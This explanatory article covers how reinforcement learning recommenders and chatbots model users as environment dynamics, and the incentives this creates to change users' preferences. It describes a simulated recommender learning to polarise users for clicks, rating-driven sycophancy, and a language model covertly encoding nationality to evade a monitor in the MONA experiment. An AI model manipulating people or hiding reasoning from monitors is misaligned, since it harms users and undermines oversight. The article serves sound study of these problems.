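# When AI systems model people as environment dynamics rather than as agents

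## How a learning system represents the people it serves

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward in future. In the mathematics, the program that chooses the actions is called the agent, and everything else is the environment. In textbook examples, the environment is a chessboard or a robot's workbench. Companies also use reinforcement learning for chatbots and for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles a person sees next. In these cases, the environment is mostly a human being. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the recommender is the agent and the users are the environment.

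When a learning system models people as part of its environment's dynamics, their clicks, ratings and changes of mind are events that follow an action, with the same formal status as a robot's gripper slipping. If reward depends on how people react, and their reactions depend on what they think, the system may be able to collect reward by changing what they think. Researchers have proposed several other ways of representing people, partly to remove this incentive, but they disagree about which ones, if any, succeed.

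### The Markov decision process

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$. The state describes the situation at a given step. The transition function gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; another name for it is the environment dynamics. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the aim of training is a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

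$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which reward counts. With $H = 1$, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward. With a longer horizon, it may give up some reward now for more later. Many systems replace this fixed cutoff with a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks each reward more the further off it is. "Markov" means that the state is assumed to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

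Two cases will serve as examples throughout.

| | News recommender | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State | the user's recent clicks | the conversation so far |
| Action | the next article to show | the next reply |
| Environment dynamics | how the click record changes after a recommendation | what the user writes back |
| Reward | a click or a "like" | a rating, such as a thumbs-up |
| Horizon | one click, or a whole session | one reply, or a whole conversation |

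Real systems fill in these rows with more detail, but the kinds of information are the same. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes a typical state as a grid of click counts, with a row for each article category and a column for each recent period, such as the last hour or the last day. Pinterest's system, described in *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses a list of numbers that summarises the user's interests, plus the last few recommended items and what the user did with each (saved it, hid it, left). After every recommendation, the newest item replaces the oldest. Practising on real users would annoy them while the policy was only half-trained, so the Pinterest team trained it on a simulated user, an existing network that predicts how a person would respond to each item.

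In the chatbot version, from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2025), the state is the full history of messages and the transition function produces the user's next message. The paper states, "For conversational agents, this environment is a user." The problem is sequential only because what the user writes depends on what the chatbot wrote. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), on choosing which of several language models should answer each turn, notes that the task would split into separate one-turn problems only if users wrote the same things whatever they had just read.

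Ratings from real users can be part of a chatbot's reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to several other reward signals.

A real system's horizon is harder to determine than the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues first fit a model that predicts, for any candidate reply, the total reward over the rest of the conversation. They then use that prediction as the reward in ordinary single-turn training. Each training step uses only one reply, but the score for that reply already reflects how the user will probably respond five messages later. To tell whether a chatbot trained only on single replies has a long horizon, one has to know what the score predicts.

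### Where the person is

An MDP represents the user through its environment dynamics and its reward, not as a separate component. How the state changes after a recommendation or a reply depends largely on how the person reacts, and the reward comes from their clicks or ratings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that, for recommenders, "users' preference dynamics are just one part of the environment dynamics" that a system has to model, at least implicitly, to earn reward. For the reward, the paper uses $\theta$ to denote the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate what the system does, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions.

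The state mostly contains traces of the person, such as clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students, Alice and Bob, who join a media platform, receive the same three articles about student politics and click on all three. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click if it next shows them both an article about federal politics. Because the state omits something that affects future behavior, the Markov assumption fails, and the system learns dynamics that are in effect an average over all users with the same click history.

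This gap in the record does not protect Alice, because articles can still change her views and her later clicks still count toward the reward. A learning algorithm can pick up that certain early recommendations tend to go with more clicks later, even if it has no variable for her opinions.

### Five stances

A modelling stance is the role that a system's design gives to a person. The most common stance treats the person as fixed background. The person reacts, but their preferences stay the same, and one unchanging reward function captures them. Carroll and colleagues describe this as normal practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, but consider it unrealistic.

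A second stance treats the person as part of the state that can change. Preferences, beliefs and moods are among the things the system's actions can alter, and the dynamics include a rule for how they change. Designs often treat part of the person this way and part as fixed background, without anyone remarking on it. In RecoMind, for example, the summary of the user's interests stays constant for a whole session, while the record of recent reactions changes at each step.

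A system can also treat the person as having goals that it should work out and serve. *MTRec* (2025) does this by reversing the usual set-up and making the user the decision-maker in the MDP. The user has a policy, the user's responses to items are the actions, and the task is to infer the user's reward function from this behaviour.

The fourth stance treats a person as an adapting player. In an MDP, the dynamics stay the same whatever policy the system follows. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, object that people watch a deployed system and change their behaviour in response, as when job applicants rewrite their CVs to suit a screening program. The transition function then depends on the system's policy, and Trivedi and colleagues replace the MDP with a Markov game, in which several parties each have a policy and adjust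 to one another. This goes further than treating the person as changeable state, which assumes that the person changes by a fixed rule.

Finally, a system can treat the person as someone to be given reasons. People are reasons-responsive, meaning they can recognise considerations for and against an action and act on them. On this view, a system may influence people only by offering such considerations. Unlike the other approaches, this one limits the means of influence and does not specify which variables the model should contain, so a designer could combine it with any of them.

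### Prediction, reward and treatment

Arguments about these stances go wrong when people conflate how a system predicts a person, what earns the system reward, and how the system treats the person. A doctor who foresees that a diagnosis will frighten a patient can use the same prediction to break the news gently or to sell an expensive treatment.

Prediction is probably unavoidable for capable systems. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof uses a "controlled Markov process", which is a Markov decision process without the reward function and discount factor, so prediction can be defined precisely without specifying a reward. The theorem assumes a finite environment with unchanging dynamics in which every state remains reachable from every other. People fit these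 assumptions poorly, partly because they can't return to the state they were in before they read something. Still, the theorem suggests that "don't model the user" is a weak safety proposal for a system that must pursue goals over many turns with a user.

Forecasting how users will react and training a system to produce that reaction are separate decisions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained at Meta to estimate the probability that a chatbot's reply would receive a heart emoji, given up to ten turns of conversation. The researchers used it to predict how the rate of hearts would change between versions of the chatbot, and over ten versions its scores correlated at 0.95 with the results of live tests. Forecasting alone puts no pressure on the chatbot to collect hearts, although a company that chooses releases by the score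 reintroduces some of that pressure. The researchers also used the classifier's output as a reward, so training pushed the chatbot towards replies that the classifier scored highly.

RecoMind goes through the same step inside a single network. The network predicts the probability of each kind of feedback $f_i$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the predictions:

$$r_t = \sum_i c_i \, P(f_i \mid s_t, a_t)$$

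The probabilities describe the user, but the company chooses the weights $c_i$. Data about users cannot determine whether a "save" should count for twice as much as a long watch.

How a system treats a person depends on its prediction and its reward, and also on which actions the designers allow, what else they reward and how far training got. Han and colleagues trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on the heart score, so what the classifier had learned about people was the same for all three. When they read the replies, the most visible difference was that the tone grew more positive and bubbly as the weight rose.

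### Incentive, intention and behaviour

A system that could get more reward by changing someone's mind may not do so. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour would increase the reward a system receives in training. A system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or capacity, or because training settled on another strategy that was good enough. A language model can also produce manipulative text because it learned to imitate such text on the internet, even if it was never rewarded for its effect on readers.

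Carroll and colleagues describe a system as having intention when it can be understood as going through "a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they add that this implies nothing about the system's moral status. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from incentive, which concerns whether the best available policies would gain or lose from control over something.

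Incentive, behaviour and intention require different evidence. Researchers can find an incentive by analysing the training set-up, before the system interacts with any users. They have to measure behaviour on people, or at least on simulated ones. To test for intention, Carroll and colleagues suggest changing how the system's actions affect the world. If the system then adapts to keep its influence over a person, planning becomes the more likely explanation.

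### Finding an incentive in a diagram

The usual tool for the first of these jobs is the causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses it to work out what a system stands to gain from controlling. The diagram is a graph without loops, in which decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for its rewards, and structure nodes for everything else of interest. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second, and an arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe when it decides.

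Take three nodes: the post a recommender shows, $D$; the user's opinion afterwards, $O$; and clicks, $U$. Arrows run from post to opinion, from opinion to clicks, and directly from post to clicks. An instrumental control incentive on the opinion exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some alternative post $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{O_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

with both expectations conditional on what the system observes. The term $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks if the user sees the post that the policy chose but holds the opinion that post $d$ would have produced. In other words, hold the direct effect of the post fixed, change only its effect on the opinion, and see whether the clicks change.

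In a hypothetical example, a political post leaves the user worked up and an apolitical one leaves the user calm. A worked-up user clicks on a political post with probability 0.6 and a calm user with probability 0.3. Either user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.4. The optimal policy shows the political post and gets a click with probability 0.6. If the system showed the same post but the user had the calm opinion that the apolitical post would have produced, that probability would fall to 0.3. Because the probability changes, the system has an incentive to influence the user's opinion. The influence also determines which post the system shows, since without it the apolitical post would be more likely to get a click.

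Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to the reward through the variable in question. The system therefore has no incentive to control the opinion unless such a path runs through it, and even then the incentive depends on the numbers. If political posts earned 0.3 from calm and worked-up users alike, the same three-node diagram would still be valid, but the incentive would vanish. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, names both links that the path needs here: the content influences the opinion, and the opinion influences the clicks.

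The method has limits, some of which Everitt and colleagues point out. It uses only the diagram's structure, so it can't distinguish a strong incentive from a negligible one. It ignores side effects. Even when a feed makes people gloomy, the diagram shows no incentive if their gloom doesn't affect reward. The method also doesn't separate good influence from bad. A tutoring program rewarded for a pupil's test score has an instrumental control incentive on what the pupil knows, even though the program is meant to improve that knowledge.

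The hardest part is drawing the right graph. Kasirzadeh and Evans first copy one from the MDP of a news recommender, with nodes for states, actions and rewards. It has no node for the user's opinions, so no path can run through them. After working through the case of Alice and Bob, they add that node, with an arrow into it from each recommendation and an arrow from it to the next state. A path now leads from a recommendation, through the user's opinions, to later rewards. This gives a system an influence incentive whenever changing the user's opinions would raise those rewards and the horizon is long enough to include them.

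## The view that treating people as state gives the system a motive to change them

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known argument for this view. A recommender rewarded for clicks can get more clicks by learning what a user wants, or by changing the user into someone whose wants are easier to predict. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that click-maximising algorithms will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour".

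A recommender can get more clicks by making a user more predictable. Suppose a user wants to read about politics on half of all days and sport on the other half. She clicks on an article that matches her mood with probability 0.8 and never clicks on one that doesn't. A recommender that shows her one article a day, and can't tell which mood she is in, gets 0.4 clicks a day on average. If it could turn her into someone who wants politics every day, it would get 0.8. Her chance of clicking on a matching article is the same as before, so the whole gain comes from no longer having to guess her mood.

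In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell says that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so pushing users towards the extremes would be profitable. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), zdgroff quotes the passage and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way. zdgroff doubts that current systems do, because changing people is hard and any gain from it would probably be tiny next to the gain from showing them what they already like.

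A commenter there, reallyeli, explains extreme feeds more simply. Extreme content gets clicks, so the algorithm shows it, and people become more extreme as a by-product. The feed and the drift in opinion would look the same under either account. To tell them apart, reallyeli asks whether training would still select the same system if extreme content did not make anyone more predictable, and guesses that it would. The cleanest test is a case where changing the person lowers reward at first and raises it only later, because a system that only maximizes immediate clicks would not change that person.

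### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, constructed such a case by extending the Markov decision process so that the person's cognitive state $\theta$ has its own dynamics. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, and each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. They call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP.

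In their example, a system can show a user named Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's score for each action depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

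A designer therefore has to decide whose scores count. In a recommender trained on clicks, the training method makes the choice without anyone discussing it, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

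If the system shows conspiracy content at every step, natural Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and converted Bob scores each of the remaining $H-1$ exposures at +100. The total is $100H - 200$, compared with $10H$ for doing nothing at every step.

| Horizon | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy content throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

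Changing Bob becomes worthwhile at a horizon of 3. Mixed plans do worse. For example, with three steps, waiting for one and then showing the content twice yields only $10 - 100 + 100 = 10$. A click-maximizing system with a horizon of 1 would never change Bob, because he dislikes the first exposure so much.

A stronger objection from natural Bob would only postpone the change. If he scored the first exposure at −1,000, converting him would still give the higher total reward at any horizon of 13 steps or more. Over a long horizon, the result depends on the reward per step afterwards, which is 100 with a converted Bob and 10 with the natural one. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for settings with two cognitive states, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. If the best long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best without it by some fixed margin, every optimal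 policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

The system can have a motive to influence someone even if that person would prefer inaction both before and after being influenced. In another of their examples, the natural person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, a system that influences the person until the last step and then stops gets a total score of 185, against 50 for never interfering, because the influenced person scores both options higher. A chatbot trained on ratings would have the same kind of motive to make its users rate more generously.

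Adding $\theta$ to the state does not remove the system's motive to change Bob. The state is supposed to contain whatever matters for the future, so a designer could include $\theta$ and write a single reward function over the enlarged state. Carroll and colleagues answer that, on the most natural reading, this is real-time reward, in which the system scores each step by the cognitive state Bob is in at that step. On any other reading, the designer still has to say which Bob's scores count. An accurate model of how Bob changes also makes the system better able to act on the motive.

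Carroll and colleagues answer the complaint that the example is rigged by saying they chose scores that Bob might plausibly report if asked in each state of mind. A person who despises conspiracy theories may well say that he would not want them even if he came to believe them.

A defender of real-time reward could instead accept the verdict. If the scores are right, converting Bob makes his life go better by his own standards most of the time. This defence assumes that the scores of different Bobs are on a common scale and can be added over time, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Letting natural Bob raise his objection in proportion to the horizon, so that conversion never produces a higher total, doesn't help either. The converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep escalating forever.

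A motive to change people does not prove harm, though. Carroll and colleagues apply the same table of scores they used for Bob to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and a training app that can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges until she gets going, and then she wants them. Many people would want the app to nudge her, even though her case is mathematically identical to Bob's.

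### The path through the user's interests

Kasirzadeh and Evans reach a similar conclusion about news recommenders without scoring anyone's state of mind. They use their causal influence diagram, which has a node for the user's opinions. At step $x$, the system receives a record of past clicks, $S_x$, and chooses a recommendation, $A_x$. Both affect the next record, $S_{x+1}$. The reward, $R_x$, comes from comparing the two records, and the recommendation counts as successful if the number of clicks went up.

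The added node is a hidden variable, $\theta^T_x$, which stands for the interests that the click record fails to capture. (The superscript $T$ refers to the transition function.) With it in place, a recommendation can reach reward by two kinds of route:

$$A_x \to S_{x+1} \to R_x$$

$$A_x \to \theta^T_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

Designers want the upper route, in which the system recommends something and the user clicks on it. In the lower route, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which then affect the next click, so the reward arrives one step late. A system that counts only the immediate click gains nothing from this lower route. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the arrow from the recommendation to the user's interests to show only that an article may change them, and make no claim about how. They also show that a richer reward, such as one that includes time spent on an article,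 adds another hidden variable but leaves the lower route in place.

They then call user tampering *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the hidden variable at some step. This requires a path like the lower one, and moving the user's interests in some direction must raise the expected reward. They say a system *exploits* tampering if its policy differs in even one state from the one that the same learning process would have produced in an imaginary world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. A system can exploit tampering only if it is learnable, but learnability doesn't guarantee exploitation.

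The definition of exploitation makes reallyeli's question precise. If a recommender shows extreme articles only because people already click on them, it should, broadly, show them in the imaginary world too. If it shows unpopular articles in order to change people, it would gain nothing by showing them there.

The definition also covers behaviour that few would call tampering. Carroll and colleagues point out, in discussing short horizons, that clickbait earns clicks now but reduces trust later. A recommender that avoided clickbait to preserve users' trust would behave differently if clickbait did no lasting damage. If trust counts among the user's preferences, the definition therefore classifies avoiding clickbait for this reason as exploitation.

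Carroll and colleagues instead say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. This includes side effects. If the best way to collect clicks is to show extreme articles, and readers become more extreme as a by-product, there is an incentive for influence under their definition, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans would check whether a recommendation depends on the change in the reader. People who disagree about whether a given feed has "an incentive to radicalise" may be using different definitions of incentive.

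### Tampering with transitions

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it is a mistake to classify all this as reward tampering, a problem that AI safety researchers had already studied. They say doing so leads people to expect remedies that won't work.

In reward-function tampering, a system interferes with the standard used to score its results. For example, a cleaning robot that learns its owner's standards from a feedback form might start filling in the form itself, even though the owner still wants the floor just as clean. In the formal version, an intended parameter $\theta_*$ stays fixed whatever the system does, and the system computes its reward from an estimate of it, $\theta_t$. The danger is that the system could push $\theta_t$ away from $\theta_*$, towards a value that makes high scores easy.

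In the news recommender, by contrast, the reward function is a rule in the software that gives a point for a click, and the rule stays intact and correctly applied throughout. The user's interests change, and they determine how likely the user is to click on a given recommendation. That likelihood belongs to the transition function, so Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as transition tampering. Locking down the scoring software would be a sensible defence against the robot, but it does nothing for the reader of the news feed. There is also no fixed $\theta_*$ to recover, since the recommendations change the user's actual interests.

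Most of the proposed remedies for reward-function tampering assume uninformativity, which requires that the true hidden parameter at one step have no effect on the state at the next. In a recommender, this would mean that the record of a user's clicks could not depend on what the user likes. Such a record would remove the unwanted path in the diagram, but the system could no longer learn which recommendations work. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore rule out three families of remedy. A fourth, which rewards the system for the clicks that an earlier model of the user would predict, could carry over in principle, but it would need a way to keep up with users who develop new interests on their own.

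Whether a change in a person counts as a change in state depends partly on how the model is written. Carroll and colleagues put the same kind of change in the reward function, giving each version of Bob his own $R_\theta$. The model could equally use a fixed rule, "count whatever score Bob reports", and treat the change in Bob as a change in state. Either way, the system gets more reward by changing him, and the scoring rule contains no error to fix.

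### A simulated news feed

To see whether a learning algorithm would find the route through the user, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. A recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each time choosing an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It gets one point per click. Its state consists of six counts: how many articles from each source it has shown, and how many of those the user clicked on. It has no variable for the user's opinions. The simulated users start with these probabilities of clicking:

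| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

One further rule makes tampering possible. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 0.75 so that no user would click on everything from their own side. The centrist has no opposing side, so nothing the recommender shows changes that user's preferences.

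They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and corrects the estimates by trial and error. They then ran the finished policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user.

With left-wing users, the policy spent most of the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users click on only one in ten of them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user, now more partisan, clicked on. With right-wing users it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. It showed the centrist user mostly centrist articles.

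Immediate clicks can't explain what the recommender showed in the second quarter, because it already had something more popular to show. The case is stronger because a single policy served all five users, yet it dropped the detour for the centrist, the only user whom the detour didn't affect. The same three phases also appeared with four types of user absent from training.

A rough calculation shows why the recommender can gain clicks overall by showing an article the user is less likely to click. Showing the strong-left user one right-wing article in place of a left-wing one loses $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$ expected clicks. If this multiplies the chance of a click on each of the 29 remaining left-wing articles by $p$, it gains $29 \times 0.4 \times (p - 1)$ expected clicks. The gain exceeds the loss once $p$ is above about 1.026, so a rise of 3% is enough, provided the recommender knows which side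 the user is on. This assumes that the polarisation never wears off, as in the simulation. If it faded after five articles, $p$ would have to exceed 1.15.

In this mechanism, the recommender gains because partisans click more often on articles from their own side, whether or not they are easier to predict. This differs slightly from Russell's argument, which would still apply if their overall appetite for news stayed the same.

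The simulation adds to the diagram an example of an algorithm learning to tamper with users, but it can't show whether real people would react as the simulated ones do, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into them. They reply that they wanted an environment in which tampering was possible, to test whether a learner would exploit it. They based the effect on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they describe their own version as greatly simplified. Their reply seems fair for the question they were asking, since the algorithm learned the three-phase plan from click counts alone.

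The choice of algorithm made tampering more likely. Large commercial recommenders that use this kind of learning mostly rely on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the tabular version because it provably converges towards the best policy, whereas a deep network might settle on a good, harmless policy and never find the tampering one. Strictly, the proof requires a state with the Markov property, which the six counts lack because they omit the user's interests. More importantly, a method chosen for its ability to find the best policy will tend to tamper wherever tampering is best. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often a less thorough learner would tamper, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call for a replication with deep Q-learning.

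Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the tampering policy with a cruder one, which recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks with whichever source has the best click rate so far. The two policies earned similar total reward. They find this alarming, because repeated training runs kept arriving at the tampering policy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. But it also means that tampering earned little extra reward, even in a world designed to make it possible, so a small penalty for tampering might be enough to make training favour the cruder policy. The comparison is imperfect, because the cruder policy's ten random recommendations include about three opposing articles on average, which polarises people a little by accident.

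Sparr (2022) considered an operator who wants users to change. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by this simulation, Sparr designed rewards that encouraged a simulated recommender to shift users' political beliefs. This is a different danger because the motive comes from the operator's instructions, not from the pursuit of clicks. Sparr states that the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening now, or even that current methods could achieve it.

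Kasirzadeh and Evans also claim only that a system could learn to tamper if their diagram shows a path to reward through the user's interests. In the discussion under zdgroff's post, another commenter, nora, says that whether it will depends on two conditions. People's preferences must be malleable in the right way, and the algorithm must be strong enough to detect this. nora thinks both probably hold. The first condition is built into the simulation, and the second is easy to meet there because there are only three sources, five kinds of user and no other influence on anyone's opinions. On a real platform, a recommender would have to separate the delayed effect of one article from everything else that happened to the reader that week.

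## The view that the motive can be removed while people stay in the model

A system has a motive to change a user only if its recommendations affect the user's opinions and the new opinions affect its reward. Carey and colleagues think designers can do little about the first link but can break the second by changing what they reward. The system could then model its users in detail, and even predict how they will change, without gaining anything by changing them. The bluntest way to break the second link is to ignore all later rewards.

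### Short horizons

A recommender that counts only the next click gains nothing from changing the user in ways that bring more clicks later. But setting the horizon to one step in the training code does not guarantee that the system will behave as if only the next click counted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with deliberately tiny examples. The "shift" in the title is a change that a learning algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a news feed changes what its readers want to read.

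Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve a learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, if moderate readers are hard to predict, a news recommender could improve its accuracy by driving them away. An algorithm that gets no feedback on how its choices affect who comes back can't learn to do this, so the incentive is present but hidden. The researchers worry that engineers who don't know which detail of the training keeps an incentive hidden may change that detail for unrelated reasons.

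To find out which methods reveal hidden incentives, they built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive the method reveals. In one, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more now than cooperating, whatever the learner did last time. But cooperating makes the next reward one point higher, so always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −1/2. Cooperating is the worrying behaviour, because it corresponds to a recommender that gives up clicks now to get a more profitable user later. The learner has a discount factor of zero, so it should ignore the next reward and defect, which counts as a pass.

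The other test is a prediction task with two random numbers that both average zero. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly predictable at the next step. Such a guess raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 now and lowers it by the other number's entire variance a step later.

Ordinary training almost never revealed the incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, even though the reward and discount factor were unchanged. Each learner's own updates still did not account for future rewards, but the selection step compared learners after several moves, when those that had cooperated were benefiting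 from it.

Surprisingly, this happened even when selection followed every move. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards when selection happens. A lone defector among cooperators scores 1/2 once, then scores −1/2 because it is playing against its own earlier defection, and drops to the bottom of the ranking.

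The same correlation can mislead a single learner even without a selection step. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero estimates the value of each move by averaging the rewards that came with it. The learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting. This can make cooperating look as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner settled into cooperating most of the time, but only from a starting point that Krueger and colleagues had chosen to make this possible.

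These results matter for companies that think of their recommenders as short-sighted. A company might train on the next click but keep whichever version has the highest engagement after a month. That choice is also a selection step, and it can favour versions that change users.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates learners through several copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with small populations and selection after every move, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

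Context swapping had no significant effect on how much recommenders changed users' interests in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. There, showing users a topic always increases their interest in it, and users who like what they see visit more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so it could have gone unnoticed in a trial with a weak recommender. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies diverge, and the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another. Real groups of users would presumably diverge too.

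Even a horizon that really is one step long can encourage some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues separate three effects of lengthening the horizon. First, it makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system can't learn a five-step plan if training only covers four steps. Second, it gives influence more time to become worthwhile, as converting Bob to conspiracy theories did at three steps. Their theorem about long horizons concerns this second effect. These two effects favour short horizons. The third favours longer ones, because a longer horizon can include delayed drawbacks of influence that a short one leaves out.

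Carroll and colleagues give the example of a trusting user who clicks on an honest headline with probability 0.5 and on clickbait with probability 0.6. One piece of clickbait permanently lowers these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3. A recommender that counts only the next click always chooses clickbait, so it averages 0.6 clicks on the first recommendation and 0.3 on each one after that. A recommender that looks two recommendations ahead starts with an honest headline, because that yields $0.5 + 0.6$ clicks on average, while starting with clickbait yields $0.6 + 0.3$. If it recalculates before each recommendation, it keeps choosing honest headlines and averages 0.5 clicks per recommendation. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

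A more recent method tries to get the benefits of foresight from a different source. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which they developed at Google DeepMind. The system optimizes one step at a time, but the reward for each step includes an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left(r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\right)$$

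Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The approval must not depend on what happens after the action, or the system could again earn reward by bringing about outcomes that the overseer didn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that at each step the system has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has an incentive to control the later ones too.

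In one experiment with MONA, a language model assessed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to base its decision on that tone. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model could without using that information. When the researchers instead based approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the rewritten application, the model again signalled nationality covertly.

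MONA's test environments contain no users whose minds can change, so they provide only indirect evidence about manipulation. The loan experiment is the closest to a direct test, since an early message affects a later reader's decision. The theorem should also apply to influence that takes several steps, such as the simulated recommender's detour through opposing articles. But flattery that earns a thumbs-up on the same reply takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't solve this problem. MONA would also help little if users gave the approval, since Farquhar and colleagues note that the system still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives it.

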